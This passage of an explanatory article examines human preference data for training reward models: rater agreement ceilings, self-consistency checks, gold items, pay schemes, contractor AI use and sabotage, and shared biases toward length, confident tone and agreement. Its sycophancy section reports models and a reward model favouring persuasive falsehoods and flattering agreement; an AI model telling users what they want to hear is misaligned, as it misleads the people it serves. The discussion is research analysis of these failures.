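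Filtering also limits what the reward model can learn. Wang and colleagues dropped contested pairs because they suspected that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Both concerns are reasonable, but some of those pairs will have reflected real disagreement, and a reward model trained without any contested pairs has little chance to learn which questions divide people.

### The accuracy ceiling

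The way raters split on a pair determines both how often two of them agree and how often a reward model can match one of them. Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A. Two people chosen at random both prefer A with probability p², and both prefer B with probability (1 − p)². The best a reward model can do is to pick the more popular answer every time, which matches a random rater with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Both results are easier to compare in terms of q, the absolute value of 2p − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice:

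agreement rate = average of (1 + q²) / 2

accuracy ceiling = average of (1 + q) / 2

When raters split 70/30 on a pair, q is 0.4, which gives the 70% ceiling mentioned earlier and an agreement rate of 58%. The ceiling is never lower than the agreement rate, because a model can choose the majority's answer every time, while a randomly chosen rater is sometimes in the minority.

For a whole dataset, the agreement rate doesn't determine the ceiling. An agreement rate of 73% means that q² averages 0.46. The average of q can then lie anywhere between 0.46 and 0.68 (the square root of 0.46), and the ceiling anywhere between 73% and 84%. These three invented datasets all have the same agreement rate:

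| Pairs in the dataset | Two raters agree | Three raters all agree | Ten raters all agree | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All split 84/16 | 73% | 60% | 17% | 84% |
| Half split 95/5, half split 67/33 | 73% | 60% | 31% | 81% |
| 46% unanimous, 54% split 50/50 | 73% | 60% | 46% | 73% |

Adding a third rater to each pair makes the estimate of agreement more precise but doesn't narrow the range, because the chance that three people agree also depends only on the average of q². Developers need more than three raters per pair to tell the datasets apart. With ten raters, unanimous verdicts are almost three times as common in the last dataset as in the first.

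If people split 84/16 on every pair, two raters agree with each other on 73% of pairs, and a model that always picks the more popular answer matches an individual rater on 84%. A reward model that matches individual raters on 78% of pairs is therefore within the expected range, and its score isn't evidence of superhuman judgment. A score of 90% would be suspicious, and the developer should check whether test pairs leaked into the training data or whether the test set contains easier pairs. The ceiling is higher if the test label is a majority vote. With the same 84/16 split, the majority of five raters picks the more popular answer 97% of the time, so a perfect model could match that label on 97% of pairs.

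The formulas assume that both raters come from the same population. Anthropic's 63% is the rate at which researchers agreed with crowdworkers, and the two groups may have had different preferences, so it can't be converted into a ceiling for either group. Carelessness also lowers the ceiling. If raters on the 84/16 pairs guessed one time in five, the observed split would shrink to 77/23 and the ceiling would fall to 77%. The developer could raise the ceiling again by finding more careful raters.

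### Whether raters agree with themselves

A careless rater and a careful rater with unusual tastes will both disagree with the other raters. Having them judge the same answers again a week later helps tell them apart, because the careful rater should mostly repeat the earlier choices. Survey researchers have used this test for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. He concluded that many people had answered without having a settled opinion.

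In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same problem affects RLHF. They examined two datasets in which people score items out of 100: PRISM, with its live conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

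By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. In a robustness check in the appendix, which used the same thresholds, 24,138 of 43,933 PRISM pairs (55%) were inconsistent. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% in the main text.

Neither PRISM figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves, because the method matched prompts without also matching the answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have given different scores because one answer was better. The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw because it includes prompts that the researchers expected people to rate differently, such as a request about how a school records grades and a request for pupils' personal details. By the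 appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were differences in the expected direction.

#### Identical answers in PRISM

The stronger evidence comes from narrower comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four classes, each with its own remedy:

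| Class | Cases | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask a better question and interpret the rating cautiously |
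| Measurement artifact: the rater misread the item or the task | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing with a statement about insurrection | Keep the rating |

The remedies differ because some ratings contain more information than others. A rater may score the Kanye reply at 87 for its balance or at 54 for its evasiveness. Both considerations are real, and asking about balance and directness separately might get stable answers. A score for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" reveals very little about anyone's values, however the question is worded.

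However, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases themselves and inferred the raters' states of mind from the content. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Generic content was one of their criteria for a non-attitude, so this result was close to guaranteed, yet they treat it as support for their classes. Inattention could also explain many of the scores, though they reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the sample can't show how common the problem is.

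#### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. In one of these three, the first prompt asked how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asked how to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the two prompts 100 and 0.

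Across the three equivalent pairs, 71% of the 281 comparisons differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30. The share that differed by more than 30 was 24% for the reactor prompts and 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in software, but only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. The differences weren't only random error, because the average score for the reactor request fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed, with many raters reacting in the same direction.

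In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse. Raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in about 8% of 392 comparisons. In a follow-up survey of 15 participants, about two (13%) gave inconsistent scores to reworded items.

The 17% is the paper's best estimate of how often wording alone substantially changes a judgement, but it is based on three pairs of prompts. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably think that "ignoring alarms" is worse than suppressing a shutdown mechanism. Both datasets also use scores out of 100, and a rater whose scores for a greeting vary from 10 to 100 might still reliably choose the better of two greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that stable preferences probably support many comparisons where one answer is clearly better.

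#### Removing inconsistent raters

Researchers in one study claim that, for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. To identify those raters, they had three AI models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. They then measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation within random sets of the same number of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary about as much for prompts on one theme as for randomly chosen prompts. Most people had ratios below 1.

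People with higher ratios gave lower harm scores (correlation −0.65), and the average scores of the more and less consistent halves differed by 13 points. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Drawing panels only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

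These effects are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The published 18.6% could be the 17 reversals out of about 91 prompts, or the two counts combined out of about 150. If it combines them, removing the inconsistent raters reversed only about 11% of verdicts. The abstract also says that filtering shifts the average score by 13 points, but 13 points is the gap between the two halves of the raters. The filter removes one of those halves, not just a few bad raters, and this would move the overall average by only about half as much.

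A more basic problem with the ratio is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who scores a mild privacy question at 10 and a stalking request at 95 varies a lot within the theme, and so will look less consistent than one who gives every privacy prompt 90. This could explain part of the link between inconsistency and leniency, since strict raters may score every prompt in a theme as harmful while lenient ones judge case by case. Removing the "inconsistent" half might then discard some of the raters who best distinguish mild prompts from harmful ones.

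This evidence alone doesn't justify adopting the filter. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they describe the filter's effect on reward models as an open question. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting raters with particular traits. Their cheapest proposal is more convincing. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

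### Repeated items and gold items

*How Humans Help LLMs* models a rater who judges a certain share of items carefully and picks at random on the rest. The traditional check is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. On three of the four preference datasets examined, telling careful raters from careless ones would take roughly 100 to 500 expert judgements per rater, even with the best possible statistical test. A rater might produce 1,000 labels a week, so experts would have to repeat roughly 10% to 50% of a week's work to check each rater, which weakens the case for hiring raters instead of experts.

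Expert checks need so many items because careful people disagree too. The table applies the model to two raters, one who is always careful and one who guesses on 20% of items. It assumes that a careful rater contradicts an earlier choice 5% of the time. The last column shows roughly how many items are needed to tell the two raters apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Check | Careful rater's pass rate | Pass rate when guessing on 20% | Items needed |
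|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert, on pairs that split 70/30 | 58% | 56% | 10,000 |
| Agreement with an expert, on pairs that split 95/5 | 91% | 82% | 190 |
| Agreement with the rater's own earlier choice | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| Gold items that 99% of careful people get right | 99% | 89% | 50 |

Repeating items tests a rater's consistency even on divisive pairs, because each rater is compared only with themselves. Each repeat requires only one extra rating. Twenty repeats per rater, about the number Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, would expose someone who clicks at random on every item, but not someone who guesses on one item in five.

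Gold items are more efficient if their answers are beyond dispute. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing items that have a highly certain answer and look like the rest of the work. A question that tells raters to "select the second answer to show that you are reading" has a certain answer but stands out, so raters who notice it can pay attention to that question alone. In experiments on the recruitment site Prolific, gold items chosen from real preference data revealed raters' behavior better than such questions did.

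Liu and colleagues used a reward model to help find suitable pairs for gold items. If that model favors long answers, some pairs may seem clear-cut only because one answer is longer, and raters who dislike padding would then fail the test. A person should therefore review the gold items and include some where the better answer is short or plain. Gold items also test raters only on clear cases, so someone may pass them all and still guess whenever a choice takes effort.

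### Paying raters for careful work

A company can tie pay to these checks. The simplest way is to give a bonus to anyone who passes, but it can also pay in proportion to the number of items passed. Suppose a rater who matches her own earlier choices 90% of the time gets 100 repeated items. If she earns $10 for matching at least 90 and nothing otherwise, her pay depends on luck, and she gets the bonus only about 58% of the time. At 10 cents per match, she will nearly always receive between $8.40 and $9.60.

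A company has to pay risk-averse raters extra to accept an uncertain bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that the company's loss from not being able to observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n with proportional pay, where n is the number of checked items, and to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus. Halving the loss therefore takes twice as many checks with proportional pay and nearly four times as many with a bonus. These results come from theory and simulation, and assume that raters know how their pay depends on their effort and adjust their effort precisely in response. They are a good argument for trying proportional pay, but a trial with real raters would be more persuasive.

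What raters are checked against matters at least as much as how their payment is structured. If a company pays raters for agreeing with the majority, they have a reason to guess what others will choose instead of giving their own view. Agreement will rise, and real disagreement will disappear from the data. Paying raters for matching their own earlier choices doesn't encourage conformity, but it does reward simple habits, such as always picking the longer answer, which a rater can follow consistently without reading the answers.

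### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

The model of a rater who is either careful or guessing leaves out other ways to avoid the work, such as having an AI do it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Their employers forbid them to use AI, but one contractor said people do so "all the time" and many had lost their jobs for it. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, told Cox it removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

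Reviewers look for signs that contractors used AI, such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and unusually fast work. An internal document tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to use automated AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. They also mustn't tell contractors what made them suspicious. Most of these signs appear only in written work such as critiques. A contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then picks that one leaves little trace except the time taken, and the company pays much more for the AI's preference than if it had bought it directly.

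A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, said they sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer, but doubted that it mattered because hundreds of other people were also rating. In a typical training set, however, only one person judges each pair, so no other rating of that pair can outweigh a bad one, although the reward model still learns from honest ratings of similar pairs.

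Reversed choices do twice as much damage as random ones. Suppose 90% of honest raters prefer answer A. If 5% of all ratings are random, A's share falls to 88%. If 5% are deliberately reversed, it falls to 86%. Cox's interviews establish that AI use and sabotage happen, but not how often, so developers can't simply correct for a known rate. They have to look for the people responsible, and each check will miss some of them:

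| What the rater does | Repeated items | Gold items | Agreement with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Fails | Fails | Low |
| Always picks the worse answer | Passes | Fails | Low |
| Always picks the longer answer | Passes | Passes if the right answers are longer | High if others also favor length |
| Copies an AI's choice | Usually passes | Usually passes | Often high |
| Judges carefully but has unusual tastes | Passes | Passes | Low |

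A developer who judged raters only by agreement would dismiss the careful rater with unusual tastes and might keep the one who copies from an AI. Using repeated items and gold items together would protect the careful rater and catch the random clicker and the saboteur. Detecting AI use requires other evidence, such as timing, written explanations or supervised sessions.

### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

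Two raters can agree because they both noticed the better answer, or because the same thing misled them both. Kappa and alpha correct for agreement by chance, but not for agreement caused by a shared bias. In the earlier example of the minor burn, a one-point bias towards length turned a 54% majority for the short answer into a 70% majority for the long one, and raised the agreement rate from 50% to 58%. With a three-point bias, 95% would choose the long answer and agreement would reach 90%. As the bias grows from zero to three points, kappa rises from almost 0 to about 0.8.

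Self-consistency doesn't solve this problem, because people tend to repeat their biases. It also wouldn't reveal that raters had understood the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both can apply their meaning consistently for months. Interviews with raters may uncover such differences. To find a bias that nearly everyone shares, developers need a comparison that doesn't depend on the raters' opinion of the original pair, such as one that uses a second version of the long answer with the padding removed.

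## Biases that ordinary raters share

Suppose a developer finds that raters chose the longer answer in 59% of pairs. The raters may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may be better. The developer can't tell which from the choices alone and has to look at what else differed between the answers.

### Correlations, randomised changes and matched pairs

The 59% is a correlation, which shows that longer answers win more often but not why. In the invented example below, two groups of raters judge the same 1,000 pairs. One group wants thorough answers and doesn't care about length. Its members choose the more thorough answer 80% of the time and pick at random when both are equally thorough. The other group ignores the content and slightly prefers longer answers.

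| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Longer answer wins, raters who want thoroughness | Longer answer wins, raters who want length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more thorough | 400 | 80% | 59% |
| Both are equally thorough | 500 | 50% | 59% |
| Shorter answer is more thorough | 100 | 20% | 59% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 59% | 59% |

Splitting the pairs by thoroughness shows that the first group isn't biased towards length, although both groups look biased in the bottom row. A regression can make the same adjustment for many qualities at once. But both methods work only for qualities that somebody has measured accurately. If longer answers also tend to be friendlier, and nobody recorded friendliness, its effect will still look like a bias towards length.

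In a randomised change, the developer picks at random which answers to alter, for example by telling the model to write longer answers to half the prompts. Because the choice is random, easier prompts can't explain the result. However, a model told to write more will usually add facts as well as words, so the experiment measures the effect of the instruction, which may not be the effect of length.

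A matched pair consists of two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature, such as the advice on burns with and without a paragraph of padding. Here the raters who want thoroughness would choose the padded version half the time, and the raters who want length would choose it 59% of the time. Matched pairs are the best way to find out whether a bias exists, but they take careful editing and can't show how often the bias decides real comparisons, where answers differ in many ways at once.

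### Assertive and complex answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether people overlook mistakes in answers that sound confident. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the style with hidden instructions. One instruction asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer, another for an authoritative, persuasive one, and two more for simple or complex language.

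Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 answers, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Other crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality. Because changing the style might also change the real number of errors, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group judged to contain a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

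| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers, whatever the tone of the answer. They reported more than half as many as the researchers in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Inconsistencies with the source text followed the same pattern, and the researchers found them in 19.3% of assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found them in 2.6%.

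Complex language had no comparable effect on the reporting of factual errors. Crowdworkers reported them at about a fifth to a quarter of the researchers' rate in both simple and complex answers. But complex language did seem to hide repetition from crowdworkers, who reported it in 3.2% of both ordinary and complex answers, while the researchers found it in 5.1% of the ordinary answers and 15.2% of the complex ones.

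This design's strength is its comparison with the researchers' own checks, because the hidden instructions changed more than the tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers' figures alone would not have separated the effects of these changes from the bias.

The checks are also the weak point. The published percentages are consistent with about 12 errors in 59 ordinary answers, 6 in 48 cautious ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With so few answers, the true size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. A cleaner test would compare confident and tentative versions of the same false statement.

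Overall quality scores also correlated positively with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). But when Hosking and colleagues made answers more assertive or more complex, the scores rose only slightly, although cautious answers scored worst. Part of the correlation with assertiveness may arise because good answers sound confident.

A related experiment compared the quality scores with ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters therefore penalize confident falsehoods too little, because they are less likely to notice the mistake and don't subtract much when they do.

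### Agreement with the user's opinion

Raters may also favor answers that agree with the user, which would teach a policy to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted the raters' choices with a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the gap between the two answers' scores is the sum of the features' effects.

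This simple model predicted the human choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points; a change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped an answer. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone mattered more than agreement, which fits Hosking and colleagues' results.

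The analysis adjusts for the other features on the list, but the result is still a correlation. It also estimates a single effect for agreement, whether the user was right or wrong, so it doesn't separate sycophancy from confirming a correct belief.

Sharma and colleagues tested human judgement more directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, an AI model wrote one paragraph that corrected the user and another that argued persuasively for the false belief. Five crowdworkers compared the two without looking anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

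These crowdworkers didn't hold the false belief themselves, so the experiment mainly measured how well they resisted a persuasive argument. The argument was unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model's scores to pick it from 4,096 attempts. Some of the "misconceptions" are also debatable, including the claim that processed food has made diets worse.

The same paper includes tests of the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It scored the false paragraph above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time. Anthropic had trained the reward model partly on AI judgements, so these figures don't measure human preferences.

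#### The 2026 measurements

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined the human data using a stricter definition of sycophancy. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and judged whether the user's claim was valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. On 299 test examples, the grader's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

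They graded three datasets: Anthropic's, votes from Arena's visitors, and Community Alignment, which collects comparisons from raters in five countries to study differences in values. The last column below excludes pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties |
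|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% share that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for agreeable answers is no smaller than the effect that Sharma and colleagues reported, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak. Only Sharma and colleagues' figure adjusts for other features. The two groups disagree more about what the preference means than about its size.

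Much of the raters' preference for agreement appeared where agreement was justified. When users made valid factual claims, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by about 14 percentage points in both Anthropic's data and Arena's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could still wrongly learn from such pairs to give agreement in general a high score.

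When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters favored the agreeable answer by 23 points in Arena and 3 points in Anthropic's data, but favored the less agreeable answer by 2 points in Community Alignment. The Arena figure may be imprecise, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

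One possible explanation is that Arena's visitors judge replies to their own messages, so a visitor who has just described a quarrel may want to hear that they were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that the set-up matters, but the datasets differ in their prompts, models and instructions as well as their raters. Later work therefore supports a modest preference for agreement in some datasets, but not the broader claim that raters generally reward flattery. Developers can't assume that a figure from another company's data applies to their own raters.

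To isolate raters' bias toward answers that agree with the user, a developer could keep both answers the same and reverse the opinion in the prompt. Suppose one answer defends a ban on cars in city centres and the other opposes it. Half the raters see a prompt in which the user favors the ban, and half see one in which the user opposes it. If the answer defending the ban wins more often with the first prompt, agreement is the only explanation, because nothing else has changed. Sharma and colleagues used a similar method to test AI assistants in 2023, adding "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument" to a request for feedback.

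### Length and formatting

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, calculated how often the preferred answer in a pair was the longer one. This was true of 55.7% of pairs in the human-labelled data for WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. The figure was 59.6% for pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. It was 63.1% for a third dataset, but those preferences were synthetic, so that figure isn't evidence about people.

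A 55.7% win rate corresponds to an average score gap of 0.23. The assumed bias in the earlier example about burns was a full point, which would give the longer of two otherwise equal answers a 73% chance of winning. Real raters' average preference for length seems to be much smaller, at least in WebGPT's data, although a reward model can exaggerate that preference.

Even the 0.23 correlation may not reflect a bias, because longer answers may have explained more. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until answers began to repeat themselves. Raters who wanted length for its own sake would have kept rewarding it, so this pattern suggests that they partly wanted the extra information. But this finding is also a correlation, and neither paper compared padded and unpadded versions of the same answer.

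Lambert warns that raters favor formatting, but this is harder to check against these figures because headings and lists often come with longer answers. Formatting is one of the easiest features to isolate in a new experiment. A developer can remove the heading and bullet formatting without changing the words, then see which version raters choose.

If raters choose the formatted answer, the developer still has to decide whether that is a bias. Numbered steps may help someone treating a burn with one hand, but headings on a two-sentence answer probably help nobody. The developer can time people as they look for a fact in each version, such as how long to keep the burn under water. If raters prefer the headings but don't find the fact any faster, the formatting makes the answer look more useful than it is. A developer who cares about appearance may still want the reward model to learn that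 preference.

### Order and first impressions

Raters may favor an answer because they read it first or because it appears on the left. If being first added 0.5 to an answer's score, two equally good answers would split 62/38 in favor of the first. An answer that 70% of people would prefer without this bias would win 79% of the time when shown first and 59% when shown second.

Unlike a bias towards length, a bias caused by the order of the answers is easy to correct. If the developer puts the answers in random order, the better answer wins an average of 69% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected without the bias. Random order turns the shared bias into something close to random error. The developer can also measure the bias from the same judgements by counting how often the first answer wins. Without the bias, it should win close to 50% of the time, with a margin of error of about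 2 points for 2,000 judgements.

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns of anchoring, in which the first thing people see becomes their standard of comparison. A rater who sees only one answer may score it too highly because they don't think of a better one, and randomising the order doesn't help. The survey recommends asking raters to rank several different answers and giving them clear criteria.

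It also describes a positivity bias. People who train AI agents with rewards tend to praise much more than they criticize. This could distort data from a thumbs-up button, but it matters less in pairwise choices because every choice has a winner and a loser.

First impressions can affect detailed ratings too. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers still marked these irrelevant answers as having more factual errors and more contradictions. They gave the misplaced answer the lower rating more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then found other faults in it.

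A low accuracy score may only mean that the rater disliked the answer. Raters also agreed less on factual errors than on any other type of error. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals.

The order of the questions also affects scores. When crowdworkers checked for specific errors before scoring overall quality, their scores were more closely related to almost every type of error than the scores of people who judged only quality. A developer who wants raters to care more about accuracy could ask about accuracy first, but the scores would then no longer show what people prefer unprompted.

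### Differences between groups of raters

Most raters might share the biases described so far, but some tendencies are common only within a group. *Bridging the Gap* cites studies in which people with different demographic or political backgrounds disagreed about which texts were toxic. Such a difference may be a genuine disagreement about values.

Suppose 80% of raters in one country prefer a blunt reply to a request for feedback on a poem, compared with 45% in another. If 70% of the developer's raters come from the first country and the rest from the second, 69.5% of all its raters will prefer the blunt reply. If only 30% come from the first, 55.5% will. Which figure is right depends on whom the policy is meant to serve.

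By contrast, if the two groups disagree about the correct dose of a painkiller, at least one of them is wrong, and an expert can find out which.

Many cases are less clear, and the developer should rule out ordinary explanations before attributing a difference between groups to values. One group may be reading in a second language or, like the multilingual raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, working for a different company. Both groups should judge the same pairs under the same instructions. If the difference disappears once everyone has the same background information, it came from a lack of knowledge. A difference that remains is more likely to reflect values.

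Matched pairs can help here too. Few people would defend trusting a false statement more because its author sounded sure. If one group does so more than another, the difference is a bias, even if it is consistent. A preference for polite or blunt replies is different, because people may stand by it after thinking it over.

### Fatigue and distress as a hypothesis

Tiredness or upsetting material might also change what raters choose. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and claims no direct evidence of it among preference raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from studies of content moderators and safety labellers, who see large volumes of violent and abusive material.

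They use a simple formula to show why such an effect could matter:

observed share = normal share + (fraction of judgements affected × size of the shift)

If strain affects 20% of judgements and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic reply, its observed share rises by 3 points. An even split becomes 53/47, and the score gap rises from 0 to 0.12. Adding raters who work under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift.

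Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. Their average would then be only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters.

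Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and propose an audit to test them. Only one directly concerns how raters change, namely that their preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. Outsiders can test some of the others on public models, for example by checking whether a model offers more validation when a user mentions loneliness than when the user asks a neutral question. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company might have designed its model to do that, so finding the predicted style wouldn't establish that strained raters caused it.

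A company could test its own raters more directly by placing test pairs at random points in their shifts, then comparing choices made early and late, or before and after a batch of distressing conversations that the raters had to judge anyway. Because the timing is random, a change in the choices can't come from a change in the pairs.

The company should also check whether more guessing by tired raters could explain the change. Guessing moves win rates toward 50%, so an answer that used to win 90% of the time might win 80%, and one that won 10% might win 20%. If sympathetic replies win more often even where they already won most of the time, guessing can't explain it, and the hypothesis becomes more plausible.

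### An audit for length bias

A developer can test for one bias at a time with matched pairs. The following procedure uses 2,000 judgements to check whether raters reward padding.

1. Define the bias and decide how large it must be to matter. Here, padding means text that a reader could delete without losing any information, and the developer decides in advance to act on a bias of 3 points or more.
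2. Collect 200 real answers from the current policy, each with a rival answer to the same prompt. The two should be of similar quality. If 95% of raters already prefer an answer to its rival, even a sizeable bias would only raise the figure to about 96%.
3. Have an editor produce a short and a padded version of each of the 200 answers. For half of them, the editor should add padding to a concise answer, and for the other half remove it from a long one. Light rewording of both versions prevents clumsy editing from affecting only one. Someone who knows the subject then checks that the two contain the same information.
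4. Assign the versions at random. Five raters compare the short version with the rival, and five others compare the padded version with the same rival. No rater sees both versions, because the repetition would reveal the purpose of the test.
5. Mix the test pairs into ordinary work, with the answers in random order. If 200 raters each judge ten test pairs, five with a padded version and five with a short one, no individual has much influence on the result.
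6. Subtract the short version's win rate from that of the padded version.

Suppose the short versions win 50% of their comparisons and the padded versions win 58%. The bias is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and corresponds to a difference of 0.32 in the reward model's score. Since the whole range from 4 to 12 points is above the threshold, the developer should act.

A difference of 1 point would be inconclusive, because the bias could still be as large as 5 points. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 9,600 judgements.

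The developer could then tell a random half of the raters to ignore any text they could delete without losing information, and repeat the audit with new pairs. If the bias shrinks only among raters given the instruction, the instruction works. If it shrinks in both groups, something else has changed, such as the mix of prompts.

The same procedure works for other biases with a different change to the material:

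| Suspected bias | What the developer changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | Confident or tentative wording of a false statement | The statement and the rest of the answer |
| Agreement with the user | The opinion in the prompt | Both answers |
| Formatting | Headings, bullet points and bold type | Every word of the text |
| Order | Which answer comes first | The prompt and both answers |

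## Combining the judgements of several raters

When several people judge the same pair of answers, the developer has to turn their choices into one training target. The simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose five raters judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of picking the better answer. The chance that at least three of them pick it is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

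With 25 such raters, the majority is right 98% of the time. But voting also amplifies a bias that the raters share. If padding misleads raters often enough that each has only a 40% chance of picking the better answer, the majority of five raters is right 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 only 15%.

The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If three of the five raters copy the same chatbot's answer, that answer always wins the vote, so the majority is right exactly as often as the chatbot.

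### Majority labels and soft labels

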